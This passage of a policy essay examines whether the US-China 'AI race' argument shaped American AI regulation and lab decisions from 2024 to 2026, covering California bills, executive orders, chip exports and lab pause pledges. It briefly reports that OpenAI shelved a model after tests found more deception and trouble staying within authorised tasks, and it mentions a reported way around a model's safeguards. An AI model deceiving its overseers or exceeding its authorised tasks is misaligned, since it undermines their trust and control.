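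The race is a much more prominent concern in Washington than among respondents to the AP-NORC poll. Transformer quotes two Carnegie Endowment analysts who say Washington officials often ask them who is winning the AI race. It also cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior aides came back to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a bipartisan consensus that regulation must not hamper America's ability to outcompete China, though Democrats tend to add that well-designed rules can help innovation.

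Officials have their own reasons to think this way. They will take the blame if a rival gains a military advantage, and they hear from suppliers more often than voters do. Social position may also matter. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did, but they also supported government control more. Most of these people were not policymakers, however, and the state legislators in the 2021 experiment showed no special interest in competition with China.

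Majorities that favor safety rules may also have little influence if, as Olson's theory suggests, few of their members care enough to vote on the issue. Frequent talk in Washington of an AI race does not prove that suppliers persuaded officials, since some may have already held that view. No experiment has yet tested whether the race argument changes federal officials' decisions.

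## Policy and company decisions in which the race argument was used

The best evidence of whether the race argument changes policy comes from actual decisions by officials and companies. Such cases seldom prove what caused a decision, because a politician who says a safety rule would help China may have opposed the rule anyway. But the details can make a particular cause more or less likely. For example, an event cannot have caused a decision that came before it, and an argument that people use for opposite policies does not explain by itself why one of them was adopted.

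### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have made developers of large models submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled.

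OpenAI (2024) named China once in its letter opposing the bill, arguing that federal rules would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". It spent more of the letter arguing that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were a federal matter, and it warned that companies and engineers might leave California. Eight Democratic members of Congress also objected, and the AI Now Institute quotes their concern for "the innovation economy of California". Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain.

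Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September without mentioning China. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models according to their cost and computing power, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He worried about curbing innovation but rejected the idea, central to OpenAI's letter, that California had no role in regulating national security risks. Michigan Public (2024) reported the veto in terms of Silicon Valley competing "in the global AI race", a phrase that does not appear in Newsom's message.

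Newsom may have left some of his reasons out of his public veto message, but he had little reason to hide a patriotic one. Fear of losing companies to other states, which is competition within America, explains the veto at least as well as a patriotic motive does.

OpenAI emphasized China much more the following August, when California was considering another safety bill. OpenAI (2025) argued that Chinese companies would benefit from state rules burdening their American competitors, and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, a month later despite this argument. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so it is weaker than SB 1047.

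### Attempts to bar state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters warned America would lose the race to China without the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters such as Ted Cruz voted to drop the ban once they had lost. Still, many senators who wanted to beat China evidently did not think states had to stop regulating AI first.

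President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 on preempting state AI laws. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a briefing by the law firm Lathrop GPM, links that order to his later one on frontier models. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so full preemption still needs Congress. National companies also have a reason to want one set of rules instead of fifty, whether or not China is close behind.

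### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, the plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, and discourages states from regulating. Several suppliers had encouraged this approach. Google's submission welcomed the goal of American "dominance", and Anthropic's also supported that goal and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

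But the deregulation had begun six months earlier. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so R1 can hardly have caused the decision. A week later David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Binding rules on generative AI had applied in China since 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that they delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months.

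Another explanation is that Trump's advisers, given their backgrounds, might have favoured light regulation even without a foreign rival. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and its repeal ended that requirement. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that voluntary testing continued and that the Commerce Department signed new agreements with frontier laboratories in 2026.

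The plan may also have weakened the case for safety in China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes how a race narrative could reduce safety in the rival country without improving anyone's models.

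### Chip exports

The Biden administration restricted chip sales to keep China behind, and the Trump administration loosened the limits so that more of the world would run on American technology. Trump's policy also changed direction several times. His administration required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed sales again that summer, and agreed in December to sales of the more powerful H200. By November 2026 it was tightening the rules again.

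Officials presented both restricting sales and allowing them as ways to win, so the wish to win cannot explain the reversals. Their expectations about AGI may explain part of the change. Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction", and an official who doesn't expect AGI soon has less reason to delay China by a few months and more reason to care about market share. Money may also have been a motive, since Trump announced that the government would take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales. None of these decisions changed a safety rule, but they could still affect safety by changing the size of the American lead.

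### The order Trump postponed

The clearest evidence that the race argument influenced a decision comes from 21 May 2026, when the White House called off Trump's signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. Some of the executives he had invited were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

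Officials had drafted the order after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were involved, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Most of the draft told the government to strengthen its computer systems. It also invited developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

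Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, telephoned Trump that morning. Earlier that week he had indicated that he would not oppose the order, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). On the call, he warned that voluntary checks would act as a licensing system, slow American releases and perhaps become compulsory under a later president. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, made similar calls. Suppliers were divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had said they favoured the voluntary checks.

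Given the timing, the calls very likely stopped the signing, but it is less clear that the China argument persuaded Trump. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* that he also talked about jobs. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote one source who thought he "just hates regulation". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who would run the tests.

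Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical text, as Pompilio points out in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The new text cut the government's early access to each model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. The second change looks more like the settlement of a turf fight than a response to China. The calls therefore delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the government's early access to each model by at most 60 days.

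The May draft was already voluntary, so the calls did not make the system voluntary. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed mandatory approval without statutory authority. Pressure from his supporters may help explain why he eventually signed. Days before the postponement, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to require tests of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

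Opponents of regulation did not see the signed order as a victory. One critic, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, called it a significant loss for Sacks's side and objected that the government was classifying the details. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that any power to hold up a release would become a political weapon. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats the order as more useful than it looks because it creates a government benchmark for dangerous models, which a mandatory system would need.

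### When the government held models back

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards, and it had no formal test or agreed threshold to justify the decision. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

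An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the Commerce Department also lacked the most direct legal route, because the administration had cancelled a Biden-era rule in May 2025. The rule would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors. Officials could have cited the race as a reason not to intervene with either company, but they intervened anyway.

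This does not mean that officials put safety before rivalry, because keeping foreigners away from the best American model also protects a lead. The government had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt the company.

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and a Lawfare analysis in October also concluded that the government was licensing models in practice. This is close to the licensing system that Sacks warned about in May. Stricter control isn't necessarily safer, and developers and the public cannot tell which tests a model has to pass or whether every company faces the same standard.

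### Congress and talks with China

In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown, but Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Critics accuse suppliers of using the race argument to avoid restraint. Whatever part suppliers had played in spreading that argument, in this case the president used it to reject restraint they had asked for.

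That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's bill is the strictest on releases because it would require developers of advanced models to get approval first. None of the three is law, but most bills fail, so this is weak evidence that the race argument stopped them.

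Anthropic had also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The United States and China have held talks on AI despite their rivalry. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Earlier in the year, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard,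 so he evidently saw no contradiction between racing China and negotiating with it.

### Decisions inside the laboratories

In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. It tied the change directly to international competition, arguing that "democracies should lead" in AI development. Google also had a commercial reason, because the change let it compete for military work that other American companies were already doing.

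In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers carried on. It said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument was about competitors in general. Dario Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, but a pause by Anthropic alone would have helped OpenAI and Google first, since Chinese models were several months further behind. Domestic competition therefore explains the change better, though fear of China may have contributed.

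In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to Anthropic's reasoning, since in it a firm that slows down alone can do worse than one that keeps racing. But the old commitment was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. A company that will pause only if its competitors also pause offers little protection in a race, when a pause would matter most.

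OpenAI held back a model while its competitors carried on. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in releases was short. The company may also have had a commercial motive, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. Even so, neither Chinese nor American competition forced OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

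*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a report from the Center for a New American Security, which found that competition around ChatGPT had pushed companies to compromise their own safety standards. The main companies trying to catch up with ChatGPT at that time were American, so much of this pressure would have remained if China had dropped out of AI.

### Does giving up regulation make a country safer?

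*Mutually Assured Deregulation* is by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University. He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight. It makes sense, he argues, only if three assumptions all hold:

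1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Being first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's in 2024. He attributes the narrower gap to falling costs, published research, open models and researchers who change jobs.

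American models have topped Epoch AI's index since 2023, so the lead has lasted longer than Abiri's percentages suggest. But no single capability has stayed exclusive for long. A country could stay seven months ahead for ten years without ever having any one capability to itself for more than seven months. Whether such a lead is worth a sacrifice depends on what the country can do in those months.

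Abiri supports his claim that good rules need not slow developers much mainly with examples from other industries. British companies that tested financial products in a regulator's "sandbox" got authorisation 40% faster than usual. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation. Abiri acknowledges that poor rules are expensive and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

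If Chinese models are seven months behind, a 90-day wait would use up about two fifths of the American lead and a 30-day wait about a seventh. A delay as long as ERNIE Bot's would use up nearly all of it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback, and they doubt that the government has enough staff to review every model in that time. But a developer loses the whole waiting period only if it would otherwise have released the model immediately. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Government testers could work during such a period while the developer trains its next model.

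On the third assumption, Abiri considers disinformation and hacking in the near term, biological weapons after that, and eventually AI that humans cannot control. In each case he argues that deregulation removes protections such as labels on synthetic media, legal liability and tests before release. Much of his evidence consists of expert warnings and scenarios, and he is sometimes careless with it. For example, he writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta published that model itself, and the leak he cites involved an earlier model. His point that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public does not depend on this example.

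Abiri also argues against an extreme position. Few officials say that any amount of speed is worth any risk. Someone who supports a 30-day test but opposes a 90-day one can accept most of his evidence.

### The case for speed

The model by Armstrong and colleagues implies that a safer developer's lead may itself reduce risk. If the most careful developer is ahead, it can spend months on tests, but a rule that slows only that developer could let a reckless one catch up. Supporters of faster development often add that democracies should build AGI first so that authoritarian governments do not decide how people use it.

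Abiri replies that being first does not keep a model safe, because others can steal or copy it and remove its safeguards. He is right that poor security makes a lead worth less, but that is a reason to protect the weights and does not show that a careful developer should fall behind.

Supporters also argue that safety researchers need access to the most powerful models because some failures appear only in them. Abiri answers that researchers already have this access and still struggle with deception and other failures. He adds that rules can leave room for research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists who had paused some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on containment measures and then continued. This is a useful precedent for careful research, though the biologists were not competing to sell a mass-market product.

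Abiri's answer to a third argument is weaker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a leader's advantages could compound while its safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a developer that slows down would give up its lead while competitors benefit from its safety work. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear and chemical weapons gave lasting advantages to countries that complied. But he offers little evidence of those advantages, and inspectors can find a chemical weapons plant more easily than a copied AI model.

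The case for speed also depends on the leader using some of its lead for safety, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. A government that removes testing requirements to preserve a lead makes developers less likely to use that lead for safety. Chip controls and stronger protection against theft fit the argument better, because they slow rivals without reducing the time an American developer spends on tests.
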